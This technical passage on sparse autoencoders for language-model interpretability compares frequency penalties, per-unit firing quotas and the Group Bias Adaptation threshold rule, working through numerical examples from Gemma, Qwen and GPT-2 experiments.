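The formula also does not carry over directly to ReLU units, because their average activity can exceed 1, where the second logarithm is undefined. Even below 1, a unit could halve its average without firing any less often, by halving its activity and doubling the length of its direction, so a penalty meant to control firing frequency has to be based on how often the unit fires.

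### Charging more for frequent units

The L0 penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of units that fire, so its average is $\lambda\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that unit $i$ fires. As in the dictionary of five units, this depends only on the total firing rate, so one more firing adds $\lambda$ to the penalty whichever unit it comes from.

In a set of research notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues blamed this for the dense units in JumpReLU autoencoders. As long as a dense unit reduces the reconstruction error enough, nothing in the penalty stops it from forming. They replaced the L0 penalty with what they call a quadratic-frequency penalty:

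$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term equals the first. The penalty is almost the same as the L0 penalty for units that fire much less often than $\omega_0$, and it grows with the square of the frequency for units that fire much more often.

They also considered a simpler penalty, $\lambda\sum_i p_i^2$, which needs no extra constant. It can be rewritten as

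$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^2=\lambda M\left(\bar p^{\,2}+\operatorname{Var}(p)\right),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average firing frequency and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the frequencies. If L0 is fixed, so is $\bar p$, and minimising the penalty means minimising the variance. Its minimum is equal use, the condition that Perrinet wanted for images. Smith and colleagues preferred the other formula because the plain square charges rare units too little. In their account, it leads to a distribution with no very frequent units and no very rare ones either.

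At a fixed L0, however, the first term of the quadratic-frequency penalty is constant, so this penalty is also lowest when all units fire equally often. In practice, the two penalties differ in how quickly their slope increases with a unit's firing frequency $p_i$. The slope is the added penalty for one more firing, and it equals $2p_i$ for the plain square and $1+2p_i/\omega_0$ for the quadratic-frequency penalty. The table gives each slope relative to its value for a unit that fires on 0.5% of tokens.

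| Penalty | Unit at 0.01% | Unit at 0.5% | Unit at 10% | Unit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain square | 0.02 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Quadratic-frequency, $\omega_0=0.1$ | 0.91 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Quadratic-frequency, $\omega_0=0.01$ | 0.51 | 1 | 10.5 | 50.5 |

Under the plain squared penalty, a firing by the rarest unit adds one-fiftieth as much penalty as a firing by the unit at 0.5%, so training strongly favors shifting firings to rare units. With $\omega_0=0.1$, the penalties per firing for these two units are nearly equal, and only the dense units have a much larger one.

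Neither penalty helps a dead unit. The penalty is zero for a unit that never fires and increases when it first fires, so it only discourages units from firing too often. The Kullback-Leibler penalty and the homeostatic rules for images also encourage units that fire too rarely to fire more.

### How a unit can avoid the charge

The penalty on a dense unit falls if the unit fires less often. In the DeepMind experiments, the sparsity penalty acted only on the thresholds, so its direct effect was to raise the threshold of a frequently firing unit until the weakest firings disappeared. The language model may still represent the feature on the tokens where those firings were removed.

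Another way is to divide the work. With $\omega_0=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, a unit that fires on 20% of tokens costs

$$0.2\times\left(1+\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right)=0.6.$$

Two units that share those tokens, each firing on 10% of them all, cost

$$2\times0.1\times\left(1+\frac{0.1}{0.1}\right)=0.4.$$

The L0 penalty would be 0.2 in both cases. With twenty units that each fire 1% of the time, the frequency penalty would be 0.22, so most of the possible reduction comes from the first few splits. The reduction doesn't depend on whether a split follows a meaningful boundary. If the original unit responded to a mix of unrelated tokens, two units that each respond to half of them would have a lower total penalty but would be no easier to interpret.

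Division has its own drawbacks. The new units must reconstruct the activations about as well as the old one, and their encoder weights must differ enough that only one fires at a time. Each extra unit also leaves one fewer for rarer features, but in a dictionary of 131,000 units, using a few hundred more for the most frequent signals would make little difference.

### Results on Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a version of Google's model tuned to follow instructions. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 units on instruction data, setting $\omega_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01. For comparison, they also trained JumpReLU autoencoders with the ordinary L0 penalty, TopK autoencoders, and Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a unit fires and how strongly.

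The penalty removed most dense units, as intended, and the rest of the frequency distribution kept its shape, particularly with $\omega_0=0.1$. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU loss but compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders. Some worsening was to be expected, because the ordinary version is trained for the trade-off between error and L0 that the comparison measures.

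A language model served as the interpretability rater. For each unit, it received texts on which the unit fired at various strengths and random texts on which the unit did not fire, then wrote an explanation. It used that explanation to estimate how strongly the unit would fire on new texts. The unit's score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

Averaging these scores over all units can hide a serious failure. The team's extreme example is a dictionary in which a small number of unintelligible units, one for each dimension of the activation vector, reconstruct everything, while all the others detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens. Nearly every unit then gets a high score, yet the dictionary explains almost nothing about the model.

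They therefore recommend also weighting each unit's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency:

$$\bar s=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Weighting each unit's score by how often the unit fires gives an average over firings rather than over units. Suppose a dictionary has 131,000 units and an L0 of 80, and 80 of the units each fire on 20% of tokens. On an average token, these frequent units account for 16 of the 80 active units, so the weighting raises their share of the average from 0.06% to 20%.

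The unweighted scores showed no clear pattern, although Gated and TopK autoencoders did slightly better than the JumpReLU variants at a given L0. When the scores were weighted by frequency, autoencoders trained with the quadratic-frequency penalty tended to do better than those trained with the ordinary JumpReLU loss, but Gated autoencoders still had the best scores at low L0. Scores fell as L0 rose for nearly all the designs, but with the quadratic-frequency penalty they began to rise again at high L0. The team had no good explanation for this.

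The weighted score can also rise without any unit becoming clearer. Suppose a dense unit fires on 20% of tokens and scores 0.2, while the other units together account for 0.8 firings per token and score 0.7. The weighted average is 0.60. If a higher threshold cuts the dense unit to 10% of tokens and its score stays at 0.2, the average rises to 0.64 because that unit has less weight. Frequent units in the penalised dictionaries were still harder to explain on average, although some scored well.

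### Is there a reason to penalise spread?

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. They had not tried the dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering a model's behaviour, or combined the penalty with changes to the loss that address feature absorption. They thought some dense units might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet learned to interpret. They also said the penalty might be "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug" by dividing each dense unit into several rarer ones that were equally hard to understand.

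A reader of the notes asked why the spread of the firing frequencies should matter, and not just their mean. The usual sparsity loss is at least related to the principle of describing the activations as briefly as possible, but the reader saw no comparable principle behind the new term. If the dense units together span a space that the model uses constantly, breaking them up could move the dictionary further from the model's features even while its interpretability scores improve.

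The team agreed that this was plausible. One reply defended the method by noting that improvised training procedures have often worked well in machine learning, provided that the evaluation measured the right thing. The reader accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores do. The team did not plan the further checks that might have settled the matter because it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

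The principle of short descriptions in fact favors keeping a unit whole. The information in a unit's on/off state is its entropy $h(p_i)$, which is 0.72 bits per token for a unit that fires on 20% of tokens. Dividing it into two units that each fire on 10% of tokens lengthens the description to 0.94 bits, 0.47 for each unit, whereas the quadratic-frequency penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The longer description is worthwhile only if knowing which of the two units fired improves the reconstruction or is useful to a person.

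The reply about evaluation is still fair. A penalty with no theory behind it could produce a better dictionary, but the evidence would have to come from a measure that cannot improve merely because dense units fire less. One such test could take the space spanned by the dense units of an ordinary autoencoder and check how a penalised dictionary represents it. If several hundred units that fire less often now share that space, the penalty has only spread the same signal across more units.

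### Later autoencoders

Google DeepMind did adopt a penalty on dense units in its next public release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|f(x)\|_0-L_0^\star\right)^2,$$

where $L_0^\star$ is the desired number of active units. In spite of the square, this term does not penalise dense units in particular, because it depends only on how many units are active and not on which ones. It resembles a homeostatic rule for the dictionary as a whole, since it pushes the number of active units up when it is too low and down when it is too high.

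McDougall and colleagues added a secondary penalty on units that fire often, whereas the earlier experiment had replaced the L0 penalty with one on frequency. An aggressive version of the added penalty eliminated every unit that fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

They also changed the interpretability test so that the rater only had to decide which texts would make a unit fire, not how strongly. More frequent units were still slightly less interpretable, even though the densest ones were gone. This could be because frequent units tend to mix features, or because a broad property is harder to put into words than a narrow one. In the second case, lowering the frequencies would improve the scores by making the units more specific.

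Such penalties have not become standard. In 2026, He et al. used the ordinary L0 penalty for their Qwen3 autoencoders. With that penalty, the reconstruction error determines how firing is distributed among units.

### What dense units represent

The case for suppressing dense units is strongest if they are accidents of training, but an experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that many are not. When they deleted the space spanned by the dense units, almost no dense units reappeared. Many did reappear when they instead deleted the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary units. The number of dense units settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

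Most of the dense units came in opposite pairs. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each unit $i$ with every other unit $j$ and took the largest product of two cosines:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left[\cos\!\left(w_i,w_j\right)\cos\!\left(d_i,d_j\right)\right]$$

Here $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of unit $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction in the dictionary. The score is close to 1 if another unit has nearly opposite encoder weights and a nearly opposite direction. Two identical units would also score 1, but the study found no such duplicates. Most units that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

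The pairs arise because a unit's activity cannot be negative. A quantity that can be positive or negative therefore needs one unit for each sign. According to the 2025 workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two units in a pair never fire together.

A frequency penalty is a poor fit for such a signal. If the signal is present on every token and its values follow a bell curve around zero, each unit of the pair fires on half of the tokens. With $\omega_0=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the total penalty on the pair is then 6, compared with 1 under the L0 penalty. Raising both thresholds until each unit fires on 10% of tokens reduces the frequency penalty to 0.4. But neither unit then fires on the 80% of tokens with values closest to zero, and the reconstruction misses about 35% of the signal's variance. Training will favor using other units to reconstruct the missing part.

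The abstract also reports that when autoencoders were trained from different random starting points, their dense units spanned much the same space, though the individual units differed. This is evidence that the space is a property of the language model, and a reason not to treat each dense unit as a feature.

In the earlier example of two perpendicular features, rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees nearly doubled L0 because the features were rare and the mixed units fired for both. But if two signals are present on nearly every token, the units fire nearly all the time before and after the rotation, so L0 gives little reason to prefer either set of directions. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that the dense units may span the right space without lining up with the signals in it.

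### Signals with a purpose

Sun and colleagues then investigated what the dense units in Gemma 2 2B track. Some track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. A model needs this information all the time, for instance to predict when a sentence will end. One unit that responded to the starts of paragraphs did not react to line breaks that the researchers had inserted, so it seems to track real breaks in the text and not just the formatting.

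Near the end of the network, other dense units affect how confident the model is. They lie mostly in directions that have little direct influence on which token the model predicts. When the researchers removed a pair of these units from layer 25, the model's predictions became less spread out. The effect was much smaller when they froze the step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the pair regulates confidence through that step. The texts on which these units fire reveal very little about what they do, so an automated rater would give them low scores even though they have an identifiable function.

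Another group of units is easy to interpret but still dense. At layer 25, 114 units raised or lowered the probability of many next tokens with the same first letter, and 21 of them fired on more than a tenth of tokens. Those for R, M, T and D fired on 14% to 16%. Other units covered longer beginnings, such as "br", and one of these fired on only 0.6%. Replacing the unit for R with units for "ra", "re", "ri" and so on could therefore reduce a penalty on high frequencies, but this would be feature splitting, without making the units easier to interpret.

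The most puzzling dense units appear in the middle layers. They fire on long stretches of text, and what they seem to represent changes from one text to the next. In one article, a pair of units in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these meanings were real by pushing the model's activations towards one unit or the other and having a language model judge which topic the continuation matched. For the pairs that responded best, 2% to 5% of the judgements were "unclear" when the judge had examples from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The directions may act as temporary slots for whatever topics are current. Such a unit has no single meaning across texts, so it would fail a test of disentanglement even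 if it matched the model's own representation exactly.

These explanations cover less than half of the dense units the study examined. Its authors suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rare features. A penalty might usefully break up such mixtures, but firing frequency alone cannot distinguish them from signals that the model needs on every token. The authors criticise improvised penalties on dense units for this reason, although one of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, helped devise the quadratic-frequency penalty and worked on Gemma Scope 2.

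### A charge for firing too seldom

A penalty can instead apply to units whose firing frequency is below some minimum $u$. A simple form is

$$\mu\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(0,\,u-p_i),$$

which is zero once every unit reaches the minimum and places no limit on dense units. It corresponds to the weaker requirement that the problem of late learners supports, namely that each unit should get enough use to learn. The obstacle is that a silent unit's frequency stays at zero under small changes to its weights, so training needs a smooth substitute for the count of firings.

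In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with an auxiliary loss with a usage target of 2%. Each input was an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarises a passage of text for a search engine. The dictionary had 262,144 units, up to 4,096 of which could be active on a passage. No units were dead at the end of training.

The auxiliary loss may have contributed little to this. The units could not all have reached 2%, because that would require 5,243 active units per passage, more than the maximum. On average about 3,457 were active, so the mean firing frequency was 1.3%, which is high for a sparse autoencoder. The auxiliary loss remained at 0.96, and with its stated weight of 0.1 it should have dominated the total loss. Yet the reported total equals the reconstruction error, about $5.6\times10^{-7}$, so the auxiliary term seems to have been left out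 of that figure or to have had almost no weight.

The same experiment gives a practical reason to keep dense units. To stop a search engine from favouring documents in the language of the query, Kim and colleagues looked for units that fired on at least 99.9% of the passages in a given language. In a collection divided equally among their ten languages, such a unit fires on at least about a tenth of all passages, which is around the usual threshold for a dense unit.

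Switching off these units raised the average search ranking score on Belebele, a set of parallel passages in many languages, from 0.536 to 0.653 on a scale from 0 to 1. For queries in Chinese, the score more than doubled, from 0.340 to 0.695. Passing the embeddings through the autoencoder without switching anything off raised the average only to 0.541, so nearly all of the gain came from switching off the selected units. The researchers found these units by how regularly they fired, which they did because every passage is in some language.

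### The Hoyer penalty

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use a penalty that depends on the pattern of a unit's activity but not on its size. In a bilinear autoencoder, each unit computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together, so its activity can be negative and rarely equals exactly zero. Counting firings would make little sense. Instead, they collect a unit's activities on the $n$ tokens of a batch into a vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ and compute its Hoyer density:

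$$D(\mathbf{f}_i)=\frac{\|\mathbf{f}_i\|_1/\|\mathbf{f}_i\|_2-1}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The numerator compares the sum of the absolute activities with the square root of the sum of their squares. The density is 0 if the unit is active on only one token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. Doubling every activity leaves the density unchanged. Shrinking the activities towards zero always lowers an L1 penalty, and the Hoyer penalty is meant to avoid dead units by removing this incentive.

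For a unit that is equally strong on a share $p$ of the tokens and inactive on the rest, the density in a large batch is close to $\sqrt{p}$, so the paper's upper limit of $p$ for such a unit is too low. A unit active on 20% of tokens has a penalty of about 0.45, while two units active on 10% each have penalties of about 0.32, for a total of 0.63. Splitting a dense unit therefore raises this penalty, whereas it lowers the quadratic-frequency penalty.

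The square root also changes which distribution of activity across units has the lowest penalty. If the total activity is fixed, the sum of the square roots is largest when all units are used equally and falls as use becomes more uneven. The Hoyer penalty encourages each unit to be selective, but its total is lower for a dictionary with a few dense units and many very sparse ones than for one with equal use.

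The trained autoencoders showed such a division. On layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, Dooms and Gauderis lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error. Stronger penalties did increase it, though in some runs the penalty improved the reconstruction. At the strongest setting, most units were highly selective, but about 2% remained dense. When the training also ranked the units by importance, by requiring the first few to reconstruct the activations as well as possible without the rest, the dense units moved to the front of the ranking.

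## Giving each unit a target firing frequency

With a penalty, a unit's firing frequency depends on how the penalty compares with the reconstruction error. Other methods set the frequency directly, either by giving each unit a quota of firings or by adjusting its threshold. The user then has to choose the frequencies, and results so far suggest that they should differ between units.

### A fixed share of every batch

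In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) wanted to replace the Kullback-Leibler penalty, which they thought worked only for certain targets and had a weight that was hard to tune. Their autoencoder computes each unit's activity on a whole batch of inputs, keeps the largest $k$ percent of that unit's activities, and sets the rest to zero. In a batch of 100 images with $k=5$, each unit keeps its five strongest responses, and training changes its weights only through those five images. A TopK autoencoder instead compares the activities of different units on each input and keeps the largest.

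Every unit that responds to anything in a batch therefore learns from it, and the method trains the whole dictionary even with a quota of 1%. Makhzani and Frey applied the quota only during training. Afterwards, each unit fired whenever its pre-activation was positive, so units could fire at different frequencies.

The size of the quota changed what the units represented. On handwritten digits, 1,000 units with a large quota learned small local marks that were too simple to classify the digits well. A smaller quota produced longer pen strokes and better classification. When the quota was too small, the units learned shapes that covered too much of the image and no longer divided it into parts. This makes sense because short marks occur in many digits, while a complete digit shape occurs in few. The target frequency therefore sets how general or specific the features are, but the method does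 not identify the right level.

With 2,000 units and a quota of 5%, a classifier that used the units' activities got 1.20% of the test digits wrong, compared with 1.35% for an earlier autoencoder with a quota per image. The difference is 15 images out of 10,000.

### Quotas shaped like Zipf's law

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, brought per-unit quotas to language models. The methods start with a budget of firings for a whole batch. Suppose a batch has 1,536 tokens, the dictionary has 6,144 units, and 0.8% of the units may be active on an average token. These numbers are close to Ayonrinde's settings for the small language model GPT-2, and they give a budget of about 75,500 firings. TopK gives each token 49 of them. Feature Choice instead gives each unit a quota, and Mutual Choice keeps the 75,500 largest activities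 wherever they occur.

If the number of active units per token isn't fixed, the autoencoder can use more units on tokens that are hard to reconstruct and fewer on easy ones. For example, the marker that opens every text produces the same activation vector each time, so it should need very few.

The simplest form of Feature Choice gives every unit the same quota, here about 12 tokens per batch. This is equal use in its strictest form, and Ayonrinde's reason for considering it resembles Perrinet's: if all features carry similar amounts of information, a firing reveals most about the token when all units are equally common. The alternative is a quota that depends on the unit's rank $i$ when the units are sorted by firing frequency:

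$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

Ayonrinde set $\alpha$ to 1 and estimated $\beta$ at about 6.8. In the example above, the most frequent unit then fires on 94% of tokens, the unit at rank 1,000 on 0.7%, and the last unit on 0.12%, which is about two tokens per batch.

The graded quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's loss than equal quotas did when Ayonrinde put the reconstructions back into the model. This is strong evidence against equal use, although the order of training may have exaggerated the gap. Ayonrinde introduced the graded quotas after a first phase of training with Mutual Choice, which doesn't limit how unequally units fire. If the equal quotas also started then, they had to undo differences in firing frequency that the graded quotas could keep.

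*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose units form groups, with exactly one unit active in each group. A penalty applied throughout training pushes the units in a group towards equal use. Increasing the penalty's weight made the units' use more even but worsened reconstruction.

The shape of Ayonrinde's curve is less certain than its advantage over equal quotas. Ayonrinde derived the curve from counts of how often units fired in autoencoders released by Gao and colleagues. It fitted those counts closely, but they measure how often units fire rather than how often features occur. Ayonrinde suggests that the pattern may be partly due to the early lead of some units, which homeostatic rules are meant to correct. Quotas copied from the curve would preserve any inequality caused by training, along with the inequality in how often the features themselves occur.

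Ayonrinde also used the curve to find units in decline. A unit counts as dying if it is among the least used quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. In the example, a unit at rank 5,000 would be dying below about 0.09%. During the Mutual Choice phase, an auxiliary loss trains these units to reconstruct the error that the whole dictionary leaves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zipf}}=\|e-\hat e\|^2,\qquad e=x-\hat x,$$

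where $\hat e$ is the reconstruction of $e$ from the most active of the dying units. The limit below which a unit gets help therefore falls with its rank, so the loss does not push rare units up to a common minimum.

Feature Choice autoencoders had no dead units. The design guarantees this because each unit has to use its quota, so the result does not show that the rarest units learned anything useful.

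### A ceiling and a floor

A quota applies to every batch, even one with no good match for a unit. Adjusting the unit's threshold instead lets it fire often in one batch and not at all in the next. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) developed such a rule, called Group Bias Adaptation, in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. The bias is the number added to a unit's weighted sum, and its negative is the threshold $\theta_i$.

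Chen and colleagues divide the units into $K$ groups of equal size and give each group $k$ its own target $p_k$. By default there are ten groups, with targets that fall by a constant factor of about 1.67 from 10% to 0.1%. Gradient descent trains the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, and does not touch the thresholds. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts them:

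$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min(\theta_i+\gamma\,r_i,\;1) & \text{if } \hat p_i>p_k\\[2pt] \max(\theta_i-\gamma\,\bar r_k,\;0) & \text{if } \hat p_i<\epsilon\\[2pt] \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the unit's firing frequency over a buffer of recent tokens, $r_i$ is the largest amount by which the unit exceeded its threshold on any of those tokens, and $\bar r_k$ is the average of $r_i$ over the group's active units. The step size $\gamma$ is 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$.

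Suppose a unit has a target of 10% and, at the start of training, a threshold of zero. Its matches with the inputs follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.025, which is typical of a random direction in 1,536 dimensions. At first, the unit fires on half of the tokens. Its largest match among 40,000 tokens will be about 0.105, so the first update raises the threshold by $0.01\times0.105=0.00105$, and the firing frequency falls to 48.3%. The largest match now exceeds the threshold by 0.10395, so the second update raises the threshold to 0.00209, and the frequency falls to 46.7%. If the weights stayed the same, the unit would drop below 10% after 37 updates, and the rule would then stop changing its threshold. A unit with a target of 0.1% would need 133 updates.

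The frequency $p_k$, which Chen and colleagues call a target, works as a ceiling. Földiák's rule lowers the threshold of any unit that fires less often than its target, whereas Group Bias Adaptation does so only for a unit that is practically silent. In a buffer of 40,000 tokens, a single firing gives a frequency of 0.0025%, which is above $\epsilon$, so only a unit that never fires in the buffer has its threshold lowered. A unit with a ceiling of 10% can fire on 5% of tokens or on 0.01% without any correction. Group Bias Adaptation therefore keeps units alive and prevents most from becoming dense, but it does not make the units in a group fire equally often.

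The limit of 1 on the threshold matters for very common features. Suppose that a feature has about the same strength on the 30% of tokens where it occurs. Without a limit, the threshold of its unit would rise until it passed that strength, and the unit would go from firing on 30% of tokens to hardly firing at all. Gradient descent can then lengthen the unit's weights, which raises its matches and makes the threshold rise again. Chen and colleagues saw this spiral in training and introduced the limit to stop it. Once the threshold reaches 1, it can no longer rise with the weights, which is probably why several units came to fire above the highest ceiling.

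The rule's effect also depends on the activation function. With ReLU, raising a unit's threshold weakens all its remaining activations, so the autoencoder needs more active units to compensate. JumpReLU avoids this, and Group Bias Adaptation balanced sparsity and accuracy markedly better with JumpReLU than with ReLU. For TopK and L1 autoencoders, the choice between the two activation functions made almost no difference.

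### Tests on Qwen2.5

Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 units on layers 2, 13 and 26 of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training text was about 100 million tokens of either computer code or Wikipedia. They compared Group Bias Adaptation with TopK, an L1 penalty, and a version of their own rule in which all units share one target.

The version with a shared target did worse than the graded one in every experiment. Chen and colleagues tried shared targets of 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.3%, so the result does not depend on one choice of target. A high shared ceiling allows units to fire on many tokens that do not contain their feature, while a low one forces common features to spread over several units. Because the targets are only ceilings, this comparison does not test strictly equal use of units. A rule that also raised rare units to the shared target would add a further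 constraint.

At the same L0, the graded version reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than the L1 autoencoders. Its reconstruction error was close to that of TopK with 300 active units, which suggests an L0 of roughly 300. If every unit had fired at its ceiling, about 1,640 would have been active on an average token. On the whole, the units therefore fired well below their ceilings, and the reconstruction error determined how often they fired.

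Chen and colleagues describe the method as needing almost no tuning. Performance changed little with ten or more groups and a highest target between 10% and 50%. Lowering the highest target to 5% made reconstruction worse, probably because too few units could cover the common features. But L0 depends on both the targets and the data, so users cannot set it directly. Someone who wanted an L0 of 80 would have to search for targets that produce it.

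They also tested whether training from different random starting points gives the same units. They ran each method three times and looked for units in the first run whose direction closely matched a unit in both of the other runs. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK. It was compared with L1 on four sets of units, selected by their strongest activation or by how far that activation stood out from the unit's average. It was less consistent than L1 on every set except the 0.05% of units with the strongest activations, or about 33 units. None of the sets had more than 200 units. These results therefore concern the most conspicuous units and provide little evidence about the rare units for which the lower ceilings were designed.

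*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, extends the tests to models with up to two billion parameters. According to a third-party summary of the paper, Group Bias Adaptation was best on four of nine measures on Gemma 2 2B, including feature absorption, where it had the lowest score. That comparison used an L0 of about 300. Absorption reduces the number of units that are active, so training may favor it more in dictionaries limited to fewer active units.

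### What the recovery theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method recovers every feature in a certain kind of artificial data. Each input is a weighted sum of at most $s$ out of $n$ features, whose directions are random in a space of $d$ dimensions. All units have the same fixed threshold, which amounts to a common target $p$, and only their weights learn. The proof works roughly like this:

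1. If there are enough random units, every feature has one that happens to start much closer to it than to any other feature.
2. The threshold restricts this unit to its strongest matches, and an unusually large share of those inputs contain the feature.
3. Each update adds up the inputs on which the unit fired. The feature contributes the same direction every time, while other features contribute many different directions that largely cancel.
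4. The unit turns towards the feature, so the feature has a larger share in the next update. After a limited number of updates the two directions almost coincide.

The third step can fail if another feature is far more common, because its contributions may outweigh those of the right one. The theorem therefore assumes that the features have comparable frequencies, meaning that the most common is more frequent than the rarest by at most a factor that grows like a power of $\log n$. Under Zipf's law, this factor is $n$. The theorem thus covers the case in which using all units equally often is compatible with having one unit per feature, and it gives no reason to expect a shared target frequency to work for language.

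The guarantee also excludes strongly correlated features. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt n$. In an experiment with 256 features, where this limit is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as the share approached it. In Chanin and colleagues' absorption experiment, the rare feature never occurred without the common one, so the share was 100%. The guarantee does not cover such pairs, so it cannot show that the method prevents absorption.

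The proof also removes competition between units. It makes the autoencoder's output so small that no unit affects what the others learn, and several units can settle on the same feature. Covering every feature by luck then takes an enormous dictionary. When all active features are equally strong, the number of units must be at least about

$$M \approx n\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{s}.$$

With 384 features, three of them active per input, and a target of 1%, this comes to 384 million units. In simulations with ordinary output, Chen and colleagues needed no more than three units per feature. They attribute the difference to competition through the reconstruction error, which makes units less likely to learn the same feature. The proof only requires controlling the thresholds, but competition makes the method practical.

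### Why the frequencies have to match

The conference version uses the term "neuron resonance" for the finding that units learn a feature reliably when their firing frequency matches the feature's. It compares this to tuning a radio to the right station.

If a feature is present on 1% of tokens, a unit with a ceiling of 0.1% can fire on at most a tenth of them. It will tend to fire on those it matches best, which may share some further property, and so drift towards a more specific feature. If a unit instead fires on half of all tokens, 98% of its firings come from tokens without the feature, even if it never misses the feature, and those tokens also shape its weights. With a ceiling of 2%, the unit can respond to every occurrence of the feature, and these then make up at least half of its firings.

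According to the theorem, the common target for features of frequency $f$ should lie above $f$ and below both $d\,f$ and a second limit that is at most about $\sqrt f$. The first limit is $d\,f$ because unwanted inputs push the unit in many directions, and only about one part in $d$ of their combined effect falls along any single direction. A unit can therefore tolerate many false firings for each correct one. In a space with many dimensions, the second limit is usually smaller and so matters more. For a feature on 0.01% of tokens, it allows targets up to about 1%.

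A ceiling somewhat above the feature's frequency therefore does little harm, but a ceiling below it prevents the unit from detecting every occurrence. The default groups suit this because, for any feature that occurs on between 0.1% and 10% of tokens, at least one group has a ceiling at or above the feature's frequency but less than 1.7 times that frequency.

Badly chosen ceilings can still make the method miss most of the features. The third-party summary of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* describes a test with 128 features, each present in about 9% of inputs. Group Bias Adaptation recovered all of them with a wide range of ceilings, but only 38% with the wrong range, and that 38% fell to 4% under a stricter standard for counting a match. TopK recovered nearly all the features with 20 active units per input, but with 30 it recovered only 24% under the stricter standard. Both methods need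 information about the data, and a wide range of ceilings covers several guesses at once.

### Rare features in artificial data

Chen and colleagues tested unequal frequencies directly. They created 384 features in 100 dimensions, with three features in each input, and trained 1,024 units. Half of the features were common and half were rare. Part of the data contained only common features, and enlarging that part made the rare ones rarer. The approximate frequencies follow from this design:

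| Rare frequency as a share of common frequency | Each common feature | Each rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78% | 0.78% |
| 0.3 | 1.20% | 0.36% |
| 0.1 | 1.42% | 0.14% |

When all units had the same 1% ceiling on firing frequency, the autoencoder recovered markedly fewer rare features once their relative frequency fell below about 0.3. With the units split into four groups, with ceilings of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, it still recovered a good part of the rare features at relative frequencies below 0.1. Varying the ceilings therefore reduced the disadvantage of rare features, though the autoencoder still recovered fewer of them than of common ones.

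A ratio of 0.3 means that one feature is about three times rarer than another. Frequencies in text vary much more than that, so a rule that already has trouble at this ratio is a poor candidate for language models.

The experiment does not show which ceilings helped. The most obvious explanation is that units with a ceiling of 0.5% were better suited to the rare features, even though that ceiling was still more than three times too high at a ratio of 0.1. The higher ceilings may also have helped. When every unit had a ceiling of 1%, no single unit could fire on every occurrence of a feature present in 1.42% of inputs. Several units may therefore have shared each common feature, leaving fewer for the rare ones. Running the experiment once with only lower ceilings added and once with only higher ones would separate the two effects.

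Equally frequent features can still differ in how easily a unit learns them, and grading the ceilings gave no clear advantage with this kind of imbalance. When half of the features sometimes appeared with much larger coefficients than the other half, both versions recovered the stronger features more reliably.

Groups are unnecessary when the features are equally common. On data with 4,096 such features, Group Bias Adaptation and TopK both recovered nearly all of them.

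### Balancing experts instead of units

Engineers who train mixture-of-experts models face a similar problem on a larger scale. These language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the familiar loop in which the router sends more tokens to experts that have already learned more, and the rest fall further behind.

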